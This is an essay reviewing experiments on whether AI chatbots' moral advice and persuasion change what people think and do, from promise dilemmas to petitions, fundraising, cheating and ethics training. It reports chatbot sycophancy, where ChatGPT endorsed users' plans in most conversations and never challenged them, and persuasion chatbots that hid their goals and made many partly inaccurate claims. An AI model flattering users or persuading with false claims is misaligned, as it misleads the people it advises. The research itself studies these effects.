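If someone tells you to sell your laptop to the higher bidder without giving a reason, you can probably work out that the reason is the extra $100. The dilemma mentions the money, and AdviceAI's arguments for selling online would have surprised few people. A bare recommendation may therefore prompt people to think of the reasons themselves, and they would then be doing what Ben does with a little less help. The bridge dilemma has the same problem, since everyone can see that five lives are more than one and that pushing someone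 off a bridge is wrong.

Participants reported that the version with good reasons raised more considerations they hadn't thought of, but those considerations may not have been good enough to persuade them. In Study 1, people who read selfish advice rated its quality at 39 out of 100, compared with 79 for altruistic advice. Study 3 used the same kind of selfish passages as its "good reasons". Someone tempted by the $300 might have felt less comfortable about it after reading that the uncle would see a "smart financial move". If the passage persuaded some readers and put others off, its average effect could be close to zero even if everyone was weighing reasons.

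Selfish advice is also a special case because many people want to follow it. A recommendation to take the money may serve as permission, which doesn't need an argument, whereas an adviser might have to explain why the uncle's expectations matter to persuade someone to give up $100. Landes and colleagues chose selfish advice because it had produced the larger shifts in Study 2, so they can't say whether reasons matter for altruistic advice.

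Reading about the two offers again just before answering may also have led participants in the no-reasons group to think again. Study 3 had no group that answered twice without advice, so it is unclear how much of the 7-point shift came from the recommendation.

In Study 2, selfish advice moved people much further than altruistic advice did. Answering a second time may by itself have made people more selfish. If the two kinds of advice were equally persuasive, that effect must have been about 4 points, which is more than half of the shift in the no-reasons group. But most people started near the altruistic end of the scale and had little room to move further towards it, which could also explain the difference. A control group that answered twice without advice would have settled the question.

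Failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a 95% confidence interval of about −1 to 7 points for the effect of adding good reasons, so the reasons may have done nothing or may have doubled the effect of the recommendation. Results also vary considerably between samples. Selfish advice with reasons moved people 18 points in Study 2 but only 10 in Study 3.

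The responses to absurd reasons don't settle whether people weigh the machine's reasons or defer, either. They show that participants read beyond the recommendation, and Landes and colleagues take the reversal to mean that people defer until they see a warning sign. But someone who was weighing reasons would also have found the argument about squirrels unconvincing, and might have concluded that the case for selling online was weak if this was the best argument for it.

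### An experiment that could separate the explanations

To separate these explanations, researchers could have several groups answer the laptop dilemma twice and vary what each group sees in between. One group would see nothing, to measure how much answers change on their own. The table shows whether each explanation predicts a larger shift towards selling online in four other groups than in the first group.

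| Seen between the two answers | People take the chatbot's word | People want a way out | People think of the reasons themselves | People reconsider after rereading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The dilemma again | No | No | No | Yes |
| The dilemma, and a request to think of reasons for selling online | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| The dilemma, and the result of a coin toss | No | Yes | Perhaps | Yes |
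| The dilemma, and a chatbot's bare recommendation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Study 3 included only the last of these. If the chatbot's recommendation moved people much further than the coin toss or the request did, that would be good evidence that they were deferring to it. Half of each group should get the altruistic version, so the result doesn't depend on people's wish for an extra $100.

The researchers could also add reasons that participants couldn't have guessed. The adviser might suggest, for instance, that the uncle may have turned down another laptop because he was counting on this one. It would have to present this as a possibility, because otherwise participants would be trusting it about a fact. If people still responded no more to such a reason than to a bare recommendation, it would be hard to argue that they had been supplying the reasons themselves.

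It would also help to tell people afterwards that the chatbot had picked its recommendation at random, then let them answer a third time. Only those who, like Ben, had found a reason of their own would have grounds to keep their new answer.

If answers varied as much as they did in Study 3, such an experiment would need more than 800 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference. Study 3 had about 220.

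### People say they distrust AI moral advisers

If people defer to chatbots on moral questions, they do so despite saying they would rather not. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, ran four preregistered studies with 2,604 people in the UK. In the two largest, participants saw the same recommendations, with the same one-sentence justifications, from either a human or an AI adviser. They trusted the AI less, were less willing to rely on it for other issues, and placed more blame on anyone who followed its advice.

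Participants were also wary of utilitarian advisers, whether human or AI. In one dilemma, people are hiding from enemy soldiers in a cellar, and someone must decide whether to smother a crying baby so that the soldiers don't find them. Participants trusted an adviser less if it recommended killing the baby for the greater good. In another, an engineer must choose between building houses for a charity and spending the week with her lonely, housebound mother, and participants trusted an adviser less if it favoured the houses.

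Much of this was simple disagreement. When Myers and Everett took participants' own opinions into account, the penalty for favouring charity over family disappeared. A penalty for recommending a killing remained but was larger for the human adviser than for the AI, possibly because people expect machines to be utilitarian. In another of the studies, participants compared four advisers' verdicts without knowing which were human, and 49% picked the consistently utilitarian one as the most likely to be an AI.

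Participants who agreed with a human's recommendation expected to agree with that person again, but those who agreed with an AI's were more likely to treat its good advice as a fluke. A chatbot that gives someone sensible advice about a laptop may therefore do little to make them trust its next answer.

### The advice itself gets high ratings

People think better of AI advice when they don't know where it came from. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from GPT-4o with advice from Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". According to The Decoder, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. They found GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced.

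People may rate moral advice highly because of its style, so high ratings don't prove good moral reasoning. In an earlier study, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) found that 299 US adults preferred GPT-4's explanations of moral questions to those of university students. In response, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* argues that GPT-4 got higher ratings because of its style. Appiah presumably writes better than most students, but unlike a chatbot, he also has to entertain newspaper readers.

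Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, reduced the difference in style by showing GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example. They also used only columns published after GPT-4's release, so it couldn't have memorised the answers. In a pilot study, participants, including 17 academics and clergy with expertise in ethics, rated the two sources as about equally useful. Eleven of these experts had to choose between the two pieces of advice and picked GPT-4's about 55% of the time, too close to half to show a preference in so small a group.

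The main experiment had 642 participants in three groups, and its results help to reconcile the distrust with the high ratings:

| What participants saw | Share of choices favouring the AI |
| --- | --- |
| The dilemma only | 27% |
| The dilemma and both pieces of advice, labelled | 47% |
| The dilemma and both pieces of advice, unlabelled | 54% |

People were strongly reluctant to take advice from an AI when they hadn't read the advice. Once they could read it, knowing which piece came from the AI lowered the share who chose it by only 7 percentage points. The 20-point jump between the first two groups is harder to interpret because the question also changed. The first group chose whom they would like to hear from, while the other two chose the more useful advice. Someone might find a chatbot's advice more useful and still want to talk to a person.

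In four of the 20 dilemmas, people were less likely to choose the AI after reading its advice. Meincke and colleagues noticed that in these cases Appiah had told the reader what to do, while GPT-4's advice was abstract. Four cases selected afterwards are weak evidence, but they fit Krügel and colleagues' suggestion that people want a way out of the dilemma. They are also a bad sign for Socratic advisers, which are designed not to offer a way out.

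### How people can distrust an adviser and still follow it

People can trust an AI less than a human and still trust it a fair amount. In Myers and Everett's studies, participants tended to rate the AI's trustworthiness above the middle of the scale. Someone who thinks a chatbot is right more often than not has some reason to move towards its view, even if they would have preferred a philosopher's advice.

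People may also think about AI in general when asked whether they trust it, but respond to specific advice based on its content. If the advice seems reasonable, their general doubts about machines may not come to mind. This would explain why participants in Study 2 were less willing to rely on an adviser that had produced nonsense, but accepted its next sensible suggestion.

This is reasonable if people are weighing the reasons, because a good point is still good when it comes from someone unreliable, as the biologist with the joking colleague found. So the gap between trust and persuasion is, if anything, evidence against simple deference to authority. It is a problem only if people adopt a recommendation from a source they distrust without checking the reasons. Study 3 suggests that they do this but does not establish it.

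Distrust may have more influence on whether people ask for advice at all. In these experiments the advice appeared whether participants wanted it or not, whereas in real conversations people choose what to ask and can argue with the reply. Landes and colleagues think that distrust may make it hard for artificial moral advisers to attract users. But a general distrust of AI doesn't reliably protect someone who does ask, or who gets a moral opinion along with an answer about laptop prices. In Study 3, a reason as bad as the fortune-telling squirrels stopped people from following the advice, but a chatbot's mistakes are rarely that obvious.

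## Experiments on whether AI advice changes what people do

In some experiments, doing what a chatbot suggested meant giving something up, such as an email address, part of a bonus or the chance to cheat for money. Chatbots that researchers had instructed to persuade got many more people to sign petitions and donate to charity. An experiment without such instructions found no clear effect on donations, and an older one found that written advice could persuade people to cheat but not dissuade them from it.

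### Signing a petition

Hackenburg and colleagues ran the largest test, which consisted of two studies with 14,779 adults in the UK, some of whom took part in both. Each person chatted with an AI model for about seven minutes. For most participants, the model argued for one of ten real petitions on causes such as child poverty, the treatment of mother pigs and the right of asylum seekers to work. A control group chatted about a neutral topic, such as recycling or artificial sweeteners.

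Everyone could then sign the petition on a separate website by entering their name and email address and agreeing to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition. The researchers counted only people who completed every step. Participants could also support the organisation with money in several ways. The table shows how much more the persuaded participants did than the control group.

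| Act | First study (2025) | Second study (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signed the petition | +12.8 pp | +19.7 pp |
| Directed charity money to the organisation, not to an alternative | +11.3 pp | +6.1 pp |
| Donated from their own bonus | +4.9 pp of the bonus (about 8p) | Not measured |
| Clicked a button to raise money, up to 100 times | +2.3 clicks | Not measured |

The chatbots had the largest effect on signing, which they were instructed to bring about. The effects on people's own money and effort were much smaller. The effect on clicking is no longer statistically significant when the child poverty petition is excluded from the analysis.

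Some people may have signed to please the researchers, who had just paid them to spend seven minutes hearing reasons to sign. Having to give a name and email address makes this less likely, although people could easily delete any newsletters they didn't want.

It is also unclear how much the conversation itself contributed, because no group simply read a written appeal. In the second study, even the least effective of eight persuasion strategies raised the signing rate by 16.2 percentage points. Much of the effect may come from holding someone's attention for a few minutes and asking them to sign, regardless of the arguments used. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that getting people to engage may matter more than choosing the right technique.

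### Changing minds without collecting signatures

Most research on AI persuasion measures opinions, which is cheaper than measuring behaviour. This would matter little if the chatbots that changed opinions most also changed behaviour most, because researchers could then use a questionnaire to rank chatbots by their effect on behaviour.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether the versions of the persuasive conversation that most increased support for the petition also most increased signing. Their first study compared 15 versions (five AI models, each with three kinds of instructions), and their second compared eight strategies. The correlation between a version's effect on support and its effect on signing was 0.05 in the first study and 0.18 in the second, and neither correlation differed significantly from zero.

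If the rankings are unrelated, much of the research on moral advice becomes harder to use. For example, Landes and colleagues found that adding good reasons to a recommendation had no clear effect on people's answers about the laptop. The reasons might still affect whether someone keeps the promise, which an experiment with sliders would not detect.

But these correlations rest on only 15 and eight data points, because each version of the conversation counts once, no matter how many people took part in it. A rough calculation gives 95% confidence intervals of −0.47 to 0.55 and −0.60 to 0.79, so there could be a fairly strong relationship in either direction. The eight strategies also had similar effects on signing, and chance alone would produce about a third of the variation between them, which would make a real relationship harder to detect.

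The correlations also compare versions of a conversation rather than individual participants, so they don't show whether participants who changed their minds were more likely to sign than those who didn't.

Comparing strategies gives stronger evidence, because each comparison includes thousands of people. In the first study, instructing the chatbot to give facts about the issue raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other persuasive instructions chosen at random. But both raised signing by about the same amount, 12 and 13 percentage points respectively. In the second study, the factual strategy changed opinions the most but produced the fewest signatures.

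| Strategy | What the chatbot did | Effect on signing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Combination | Chose freely among all the other strategies | +23.7 pp |
| Concrete plan | Had the person work out when, where and how to act | +21.2 pp |
| Growing commitment | Led the person from shared values to an explicit pledge | +20.6 pp |
| Facts about the issue | Gave evidence and expert findings | +16.2 pp |

The other four strategies, which included emotional appeals and asking people to imagine regretting doing nothing, had results between those in the last two rows. In the laptop example, a chatbot using the factual strategy might explain how broken promises damage families, while one using the planning strategy would ask what time tonight you are going to message your uncle. The planning strategy might do more to help your uncle, even if the factual one does more to improve your opinion of promises.

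Because signing rose mainly among existing supporters and opinions changed mainly among other people, Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that changing minds and prompting action are distinct processes. They checked whether supporters' opinion ratings had stayed the same only because those ratings were already near the top of the scale, but this did not explain the difference.

A simpler account, in which people sign only if their support is at least 6 out of 7, would also produce this pattern. A chat that moved an opponent from 2 to 4 would change that person's mind substantially without producing a signature, while a supporter at 6 who hadn't yet signed would need only a reminder. Opinions would still matter a lot for behaviour, but seven minutes would rarely be long enough to turn an opponent into someone who acts. A series of conversations might be long enough, and the factual strategy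 could then turn out to be the best.

Either way, the result suggests that a chatbot can help people act on values they already hold. This is a modest kind of moral enhancement, and it avoids the objection that the machine is imposing its own values. But it doesn't meet Lara's standard, because someone can go from vague agreement to a pledge without examining the cause.

### A chatbot against professional fundraisers

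In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, an overlapping team tested whether a chatbot could raise more money than professional fundraisers. They recruited 18 canvassers from a UK firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, and the best could win up to £1,000. The chatbot was Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model instructed to explain what individual donations achieve.

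The 2,888 potential donors chatted by text, and the researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a human or an AI. Afterwards they could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control group that had chatted about something else, people who talked to a human canvasser gave 6.6p more and people who talked to the AI gave 21.3p more.

The share of people who gave something was 6.0 percentage points higher after talking to the AI than after talking to a canvasser. The gap was larger in the amount donors gave, which averaged 12.9p more among those who had talked to the AI.

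This effect is more than twice the 8p in the petition study, where the average bonus was larger. The petition chatbots were instructed to get a signature, so any donation was a by-product, while Save the Children's chatbot was used only to raise money.

The canvassers were at a disadvantage because they normally rely on talking to people, and here they had to type. They also couldn't paste in prepared text or start writing while waiting for a reply. The experiment shows that AI is better at raising small sums by text message, but not that it is better at fundraising in general.

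In September 2026, about four and a half months later, the researchers gave the same people another £1 and the same choice. Neither the AI's effect nor the canvassers' was still detectable. The AI's lead had fallen from 14.7p to 1.4p, with a confidence interval from −2.2p to 5.0p. Some fading is to be expected, since one appeal for one donation isn't meant to create a habit, and people may feel they have already given enough. Still, the result is discouraging for anyone hoping that a single chat will make people more generous.

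Effects on opinions lasted slightly better. In the same project's experiments on UK policy questions, people who had talked to an AI initially moved 12.9 points towards its side on a 100-point scale. Five to ten months later, they were still 1.9 points closer to it than the control group.

### Why the chatbot won its debates

The policy experiments also help explain the AI's advantage. The researchers recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues and paid them to prepare. The AI still moved opinions about 6 points further than they did. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This narrowed the gap to 4.1 points.

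The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared only when the researchers made it write messages of about the debaters' length and at their speed. Its lead was then 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6. Without these limits, the AI wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54.

The restriction cut the number of factual claims the AI made in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across human and AI persuaders, those who made more claims changed more opinions, and the total number of claims predicted opinion change better than the number of accurate ones. Participants seemed poor at spotting false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

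The researchers slowed the AI only in the experiment on opinions, so the fundraising chatbot might not have lost its lead at human speed too. The petition studies also suggest that adding more facts about an issue affects behaviour less than opinions. Ordinary chatbots write faster than people anyway. For someone seeking moral advice, it is more worrying that a long and partly false answer can be as convincing as a long and accurate one.

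### Moving money from one charity to another

Some other donation experiments focus more on where people give than on how much. White, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing effective charitable giving with personalized LLM conversations*, had 1,952 people divide $1 between their favourite charity and the Against Malaria Foundation, which evaluators rate as one of the world's most effective charities. A personalised conversation with an LLM increased the amount going to the foundation by 46.6% compared with a control conversation. A fixed persuasive message, also written by an LLM, increased it by 28.7%.

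These are relative increases. If the control group gave the foundation 30 cents of each dollar, for example, the conversation would have added about 14 cents and the message about 9. The participants couldn't keep any of the money, so following the chatbot's advice only meant giving less to a charity they liked better. Besides being personalised, the conversation let people ask questions and raise doubts, and any of these features could explain why it had a greater effect than the message.

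In this experiment, AI moved money towards a charity chosen for its effectiveness. In the petition studies, however, chatbots moved money away from GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities, by making people less likely to choose it over the petition's sponsor. Whether AI persuasion improves people's giving therefore depends on who writes the AI's instructions.

Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, compared short appeals written by GPT-4.5 with ones written by people. In two experiments, with 658 and 642 participants in the US, each participant saw six social media posts for different cancer charities and could divide a 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. The human writers were people trained in behavioural science in the first experiment and ordinary people competing for a $10 prize in the second.

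In the first experiment, each AI post received an average of 14.2% of the bonus, compared with 12.7% for each human post. In the second, the figures were 13.3% and 10.5%. These differences are statistically significant, but they amount to 0.15 and 0.28 of a cent. The money for all six posts came from the same 10 cents, and every group saw appeals before choosing, so the experiments do not show that the AI's posts made people give more in total.

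Tailoring posts to the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity increased donations in the second experiment but not in the first. Posts tailored to the wrong kind of reader raised less than correctly tailored ones in the second experiment, and mismatched posts written by AI got fewer likes in both. Tailoring advice to a wrong guess about the user may work less well than not tailoring it at all.

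The one study here on meat, *Changes in attitudes toward meat consumption* (Karakaş and Jaeger, 2025), measured attitudes but not behaviour. Its 101 participants answered questions before and after a brief conversation with ChatGPT. Afterwards, they felt less committed to eating meat and less convinced that it is necessary and natural, but no less convinced that it is normal and nice.

The study had no control group, so it can't show how much of the change came from the conversation. People who have just discussed the case against meat can easily guess which answers the researchers hope for. The study also gives no information about what people ate, whereas receipts showed what students bought after the classes on meat ethics at Riverside. If people still think meat is nice, that belief probably matters more than their other beliefs about meat when they are hungry.

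### Advice to cheat and advice to be honest

The experiments so far pushed people towards acts that most would regard as good or at least harmless. Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023), in *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, tested both advice to be honest and advice to lie. Their 1,817 participants rolled a die in private and reported the result. The researchers paid a randomly chosen tenth of them 50p per point reported, up to £3 for a six. They couldn't tell whether any particular person had lied, but honest reports average 3.5, so a higher average reveals lying in the group.

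Before reporting, most participants read a short passage that encouraged either honesty or cheating. Either another person or an AI had written it. The table shows the average report for participants who knew there was a 50% chance that an AI had written their passage and a 50% chance that a person had.

| Advice | Written by AI | Written by a person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Be honest | 4.01 | 3.93 |
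| Cheat | 4.60 | 4.59 |

Participants who read no advice reported an average of 3.99, so they were already lying somewhat. Advice to cheat increased the lying, while advice to be honest made no detectable difference. If everyone had been honest, about 17% would have reported a six, but 21% did so without advice and 32% did after an AI had encouraged cheating. People who were told for certain that an AI had written the advice to cheat still lied more than those who read no advice, reporting an average of 4.62.

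The finding about honest advice is less certain than it seems. Without advice, lying had raised the average by only 0.49, so honest advice could have lowered it by at most that much. The confidence interval for the effect of the AI's honest advice runs from a fall of 0.28 to a rise of 0.31, so the advice could have removed about half of the lying without the experiment detecting it.

The AI was also primitive by current standards. Leib and colleagues used GPT-J, an open model from 2021, and trained it further on the advice that people had written. They then kept only the output that was coherent and gave clear advice. Given this training and filtering, it isn't surprising that the AI's advice had about the same effect as the human advice. The experiment shows little about how a conversation with a modern chatbot would affect people.

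The reason the two kinds of advice differed in effect may carry over. People who read advice to cheat rated inflating a report as more acceptable (34 against 26 out of 100) and more common than people who read honest advice did. The advice to cheat may have given them an excuse for something they were already tempted to do, which honest advice did not. Similarly, Wolff's participants moved further towards selfish choices after selfish advice than away from them after altruistic advice, at least when they thought an AI had written the advice.

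Selfish advice can also partly excuse people in the eyes of others. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025), participants could give up some of their own money to punish someone who had behaved selfishly. Compared with when the selfish person had received no advice, they punished less if the person had received selfish advice and more if the person had ignored advice to be generous. They punished people similarly whether the adviser was an AI or a human, although they held people more responsible for following selfish advice from an AI.

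Chatbots persuaded people to give to charity, but advice to be honest had little effect on people who rolled the die. One possible reason is that the fundraising chatbot told people things they didn't know, such as what a small donation can pay for, whereas everyone who rolled the die already knew that lying was wrong. The chatbots in the charity experiments were also much better models, and most of them could answer objections. To help separate these explanations, researchers could have a current chatbot discuss the die roll with people, arguing for honesty with some and for cheating with others.

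The source of the advice did matter in later experiments by Babin and Chauhan (2026), reported in *Chatbot or Humanaut?*. According to the 2024 appendix to an earlier version of the paper, people played three games in which helping others can mean earning less or taking a risk. In one, the dictator game, a player decides how much of a sum to share with someone else. People shared and cooperated more after human advice than after AI advice, and they were willing to pay more for human advice.

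This may be because the advice itself differed, rather than because people discount advice written by a machine. Babin and Chauhan found that humans gave more specific advice and appealed more to social norms, while the AI guided people through the reasoning and brought in ideas about risk and strategy. Someone who asks whether to share $10 may well keep more of it if the advice is about strategy. Leib and colleagues, by contrast, had made the AI's advice resemble the human advice as closely as they could.

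### When nobody tells the chatbot to persuade

Asking a chatbot about a promise to an uncle is different from talking to one that steers users towards a petition, because the petition chatbots had a fixed goal and instructions not to reveal it. An ordinary chatbot has no fixed goal for who gets the laptop, and its recommendation can depend on what the user seems to want.

The experiment by Maier and colleagues comes closest to ordinary advice. Participants decided how to split £97 between themselves and a malaria charity. The researchers told ChatGPT what the decision was and instructed it to stay on topic, but did not tell it which choice to encourage. The chatbot explicitly or implicitly endorsed the person's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and never challenged a plan outright. This is an example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter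 its user at the expense of good advice.

An adviser that agrees with people gives them little reason to change their plans. Participants' initial plans accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in what they finally gave, which helps explain why their average donation didn't clearly differ from that of people who got no advice. Advised participants also weren't significantly more confident in their decisions.

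But the design may have made the advice look weaker than it is, because advised participants had to state a plan before the conversation, and people like to stick to what they have said. Someone who comes to a chatbot with no plan may be easier to influence.

Other differences between the experiments and real life could make the measured effects too high or too low. In the petition and fundraising studies, researchers paid people to listen, and they rightly warn that a political campaign would struggle to hold strangers' attention for ten minutes. This is less of a problem for moral advice, because people who ask for it are already listening. They may also be undecided and so more open to influence. But many will already favour one option, and they can keep rephrasing the question until the chatbot endorses it.

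Small stakes are a more serious limitation. Nobody in these experiments had to give up money they had brought with them, and the largest certain sum at risk was a £4 bonus. Losing $100 on a laptop, reporting a colleague or moving back home to look after a parent would be a larger sacrifice. Advice might have less effect when the right choice requires a large sacrifice, or it might have more, because people think harder about such choices and have more reason to look for help.

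The trial by Luettgau and colleagues offers some evidence about larger decisions, although the advice concerned health, careers and relationships and wasn't specifically moral. Participants chose which of these topics to discuss with GPT-4o. More than 60% of people who received high-stakes advice said they had followed it, with the stakes judged by how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming the advice was. People with the most serious problems were the least likely to say they had followed the advice, but 62% of them said they had.

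Of the people who discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice, but so did 59.5% of the control group, who chatted about their hobbies. People evidently say yes to this question quite easily. Some had probably planned to see a doctor or apologise to their sister anyway, and the chatbot merely agreed.

A better test would start with people who already intend to ask a chatbot about a real moral decision. Researchers could ask a random half of them to decide before consulting the chatbot. They would then find out what everyone did, if possible from someone other than the participant. They would need many participants, because the decisions would vary, and they would have to leave out urgent cases. They would also have to record what each chatbot recommended. Otherwise, a chatbot that persuaded half its users to keep a promise and the other half to break one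 would appear to have no effect.

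## How AI advice compares with training

None of the people in those experiments took an ethics course, so the results can't show whether a chatbot changes conduct more than training does. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to an AI adviser or a training programme and observing what they do, but as of December 2026 nobody appears to have published such a trial.

The closest studies each lack some part of a full comparison between AI advice and ethics training. Leib and colleagues compared AI advice with human advice and measured real dishonesty, but the human advice was a short passage of text, not a course. Other researchers have used AI to deliver ethics training without comparing it to a human-led version. Others have compared AI with people and written text, but mainly measured opinions.

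### A chatbot for practising intervention

Bystander training teaches people to step in when someone is bullying or insulting another person. Many trained people still hesitate, often because they lack confidence. In *Supporting Bystander Intervention Through Conversational AI*, Bae, Trenfield and colleagues tested whether practising with a chatbot could build that confidence.

The chatbot, built on Anthropic's Claude, taught five responses: confronting the person, creating a distraction, getting help, checking on the target later and recording what happened. It then described situations involving racism, sexism, bullying or pressure to drink, asked the student for at least three ways to respond, and commented on the answers.

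In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 91 students at a private US college to four weekly ten-minute sessions with the chatbot, four weekly journal entries about intervening, or neither. On a five-point scale, willingness to intervene rose by 0.44 points more in the chatbot group than in the group that did neither (p = 0.04). But only 9 of the 19 chatbot users answered the second survey, and 5 answered the last one a month later. If the students who stopped answering were the ones who found the chatbot useless, the study overestimates the chatbot's effect.

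The second study, of 120 students from across the US, kept more of its participants. After two weekly sessions, confidence on a 100-point scale had risen 12.9 points more in the chatbot group than in the control group. The estimates imply that this difference had shrunk to about 5 points a month later. The 12.9-point figure is a little uncertain, because the published averages show the control group as slightly more confident than the chatbot group after the sessions. The averages for the control and journaling groups may have been swapped.

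Neither study found that the chatbot clearly improved confidence or willingness more than journaling did. Some of the benefit may therefore come from spending time thinking about the subject.

The researchers also asked students how often they had intervened in real situations over the past month, and found no significant effect. In the second study, the estimate favoured the chatbot group over the control group by 13 points out of 100, but the confidence interval ran from 17 points worse to 42 points better. This result is consistent with the chatbot making students much more likely to intervene, or somewhat less likely.

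Bae and colleagues cite a programme on workplace bullying at a New Zealand healthcare company as a rough guide to what human-led training achieves. Employees' attitudes improved after the training but slipped back over the following weeks, so the effects of courses evidently can fade too.

### AI in the seminar room

AI can also chair a class discussion or take part in it. In *Ethics Training Agents*, Seo, Jang and colleagues (2026) had 45 science and engineering students in South Korea discuss a smart lens with a tiny camera that extends the wearer's memory. Each group had three students and three AI participants. One AI emphasised people whom designers tend to overlook, another duties, and the third practicality. A separate AI chaired the discussion and kept time.

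After about an hour, students rated their ethical awareness (d = 1.43) and their ability to reason about consequences (d = 1.28) much higher than before. By comparison, the average effect on moral judgement in Watts and colleagues' meta-analysis of science ethics courses was 0.25.

The comparison is unfair to the courses. Seo and colleagues asked students whether they agreed with statements such as "I am aware that product design can unintentionally disadvantage certain groups." Anyone who has just spent an hour listing the people a product might harm will probably agree more strongly, whoever led the discussion. The study also had no control group. Seo and colleagues explain that removing the AI participants would have left a smaller group, while replacing them with students would have changed more than the presence of AI. That is a real difficulty, but even a group that only answered the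 questions twice would have helped.

In *When Machines Join the Moral Circle*, Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2026) asked 217 participants to discuss in groups of three whether a self-driving car should protect its passenger, protect pedestrians or choose at random. Some groups had three humans, while in others a GPT-5 chatbot posing as a student took one person's place. The chatbot was either supportive or contrarian, and only about a quarter of the people who talked to it identified it as an AI.

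After ten minutes of discussion, 20.5% of participants changed their choice. The estimated rate was 17% in the all-human groups, 21% with the supportive AI and 30% with the contrarian AI, but these differences could easily be due to chance. The contrarian AI might still have a large effect, since the confidence interval for its groups ran from 15% to 51%.

The discussions did change. Students working with the supportive AI gave reasons or qualifications for 86% of their claims, compared with 76% in the all-human groups. This is some evidence that an AI can replace a fellow student without making the discussion worse. It doesn't show whether an AI can replace a teacher, because none of the groups had one.

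### The same arguments from a chatbot, a person and a page

Courses deliver arguments, among other things, and a chatbot may or may not deliver them better than a person or a handout. Walter (2025) compared the three in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*. He recruited Americans who leaned one way or the other on whether the US should admit fewer immigrants, and tried to move them towards the middle. Some chatted with GPT-4o. Others chatted with a participant from the opposite side, who would earn $1 for changing their mind. The rest read a list of arguments, which the chatbot and the human persuaders also had.

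| Source of the arguments | Average move towards the middle, on a seven-point scale |
| --- | --- |
| Chatbot | 0.14 |
| Paid human | 0.10 |
| Written list | 0.24 |

Afterwards, the three groups' average distances from the middle did not differ significantly. Walter's abstract describes all three methods as effective, but the change among people who talked to a human could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14). The written list did at least as well as the chatbot, even though people enjoyed the chatbot more and felt it addressed their concerns better.

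Even the list may have had less effect than the table suggests, because Walter had no untreated group and excluded everyone who started exactly in the middle. Someone who usually holds a middle position but happened to lean to one side that day would probably have moved back without reading anything.

In the one part of the experiment that involved real money, participants could give some of a $1 bonus to someone with the opposite view. They gave an average of 20 to 25 cents, whichever method they had experienced.

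The paid humans were ordinary participants, not teachers or trained persuaders, so Walter's result doesn't show that chatbots match good teaching. It does show why a trial needs a group that reads the same arguments on a page. Without one, researchers might credit the chatbot with an effect that the text alone would have had. Whether a conversation works better than text may depend on the topic, since White and colleagues found that a personalised conversation moved more money to an effective charity than a fixed message did.

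### How quickly the effect fades

Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, randomly assigned 2,877 US adults to a short conversation with GPT-4o or to no conversation. The chatbot argued for transgender rights over about six exchanges, with instructions to appeal to values the person had endorsed in a questionnaire. The estimates in the table adjust for differences between the groups and for dropout.

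| Outcome | Straight after | One week later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Support for transgender rights | 0.09 standard deviations | 0.09 standard deviations |
| Intention to act, such as by signing a petition | 0.23 standard deviations | 0.04 standard deviations |
| Warmth towards transgender people, out of 100 | 3.9 points | 1.7 points |

After a week, none of the estimates is statistically distinguishable from zero. For support, this is because more than half of the participants had dropped out, which made the estimate less precise, and not because the effect shrank. The effect on intentions, the closest thing to conduct that the study measured, does seem to have faded.

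Crabtree and colleagues modelled the chatbot on a method in which human canvassers hold sympathetic, non-judgemental conversations. They cite an experiment in which brief doorstep conversations of this kind reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. Although that is much longer than the week reported for the chatbot, the two experiments were years apart and had different participants, and nobody has yet compared the methods by assigning people to either a chatbot or a canvasser.

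The effects of a chat sometimes last longer. Teng and colleagues reported shifts in moral judgement after two weeks. Walter had a chatbot argue for keeping US support for Ukraine at its current level, and its effect was still detectable after a month. But he compared it with a chatbot instructed to strengthen people's existing views, which probably made the persuasive one look more effective.

### A class beside a chat

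Without a direct trial, the effects of training and AI advice can only be compared across separate studies, which is less reliable. *Information ethics education and artificial intelligence ethical judgment among university students* reports that a four-week ethics module improved students' judgements about AI ethics by a d of 0.75 compared with usual coursework, and that part of the gain remained four weeks later. Lyu and colleagues' rule-based chatbot raised people's rule-based scores by a d of 0.77 compared with a control group.

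These similar effect sizes measure different things. The module was meant to improve students' judgement. The chatbot pushed people towards one moral outlook, and its counterpart pushed others about as far towards another, so a large d doesn't show whether anyone's judgement improved.

Comparing what people do avoids some of these problems. Two of the stronger studies are Schwitzgebel and colleagues' 2017 trial of a class on meat ethics and Hackenburg and colleagues' second petition experiment.

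| | Class on meat ethics | AI chat about a petition |
| --- | --- | --- |
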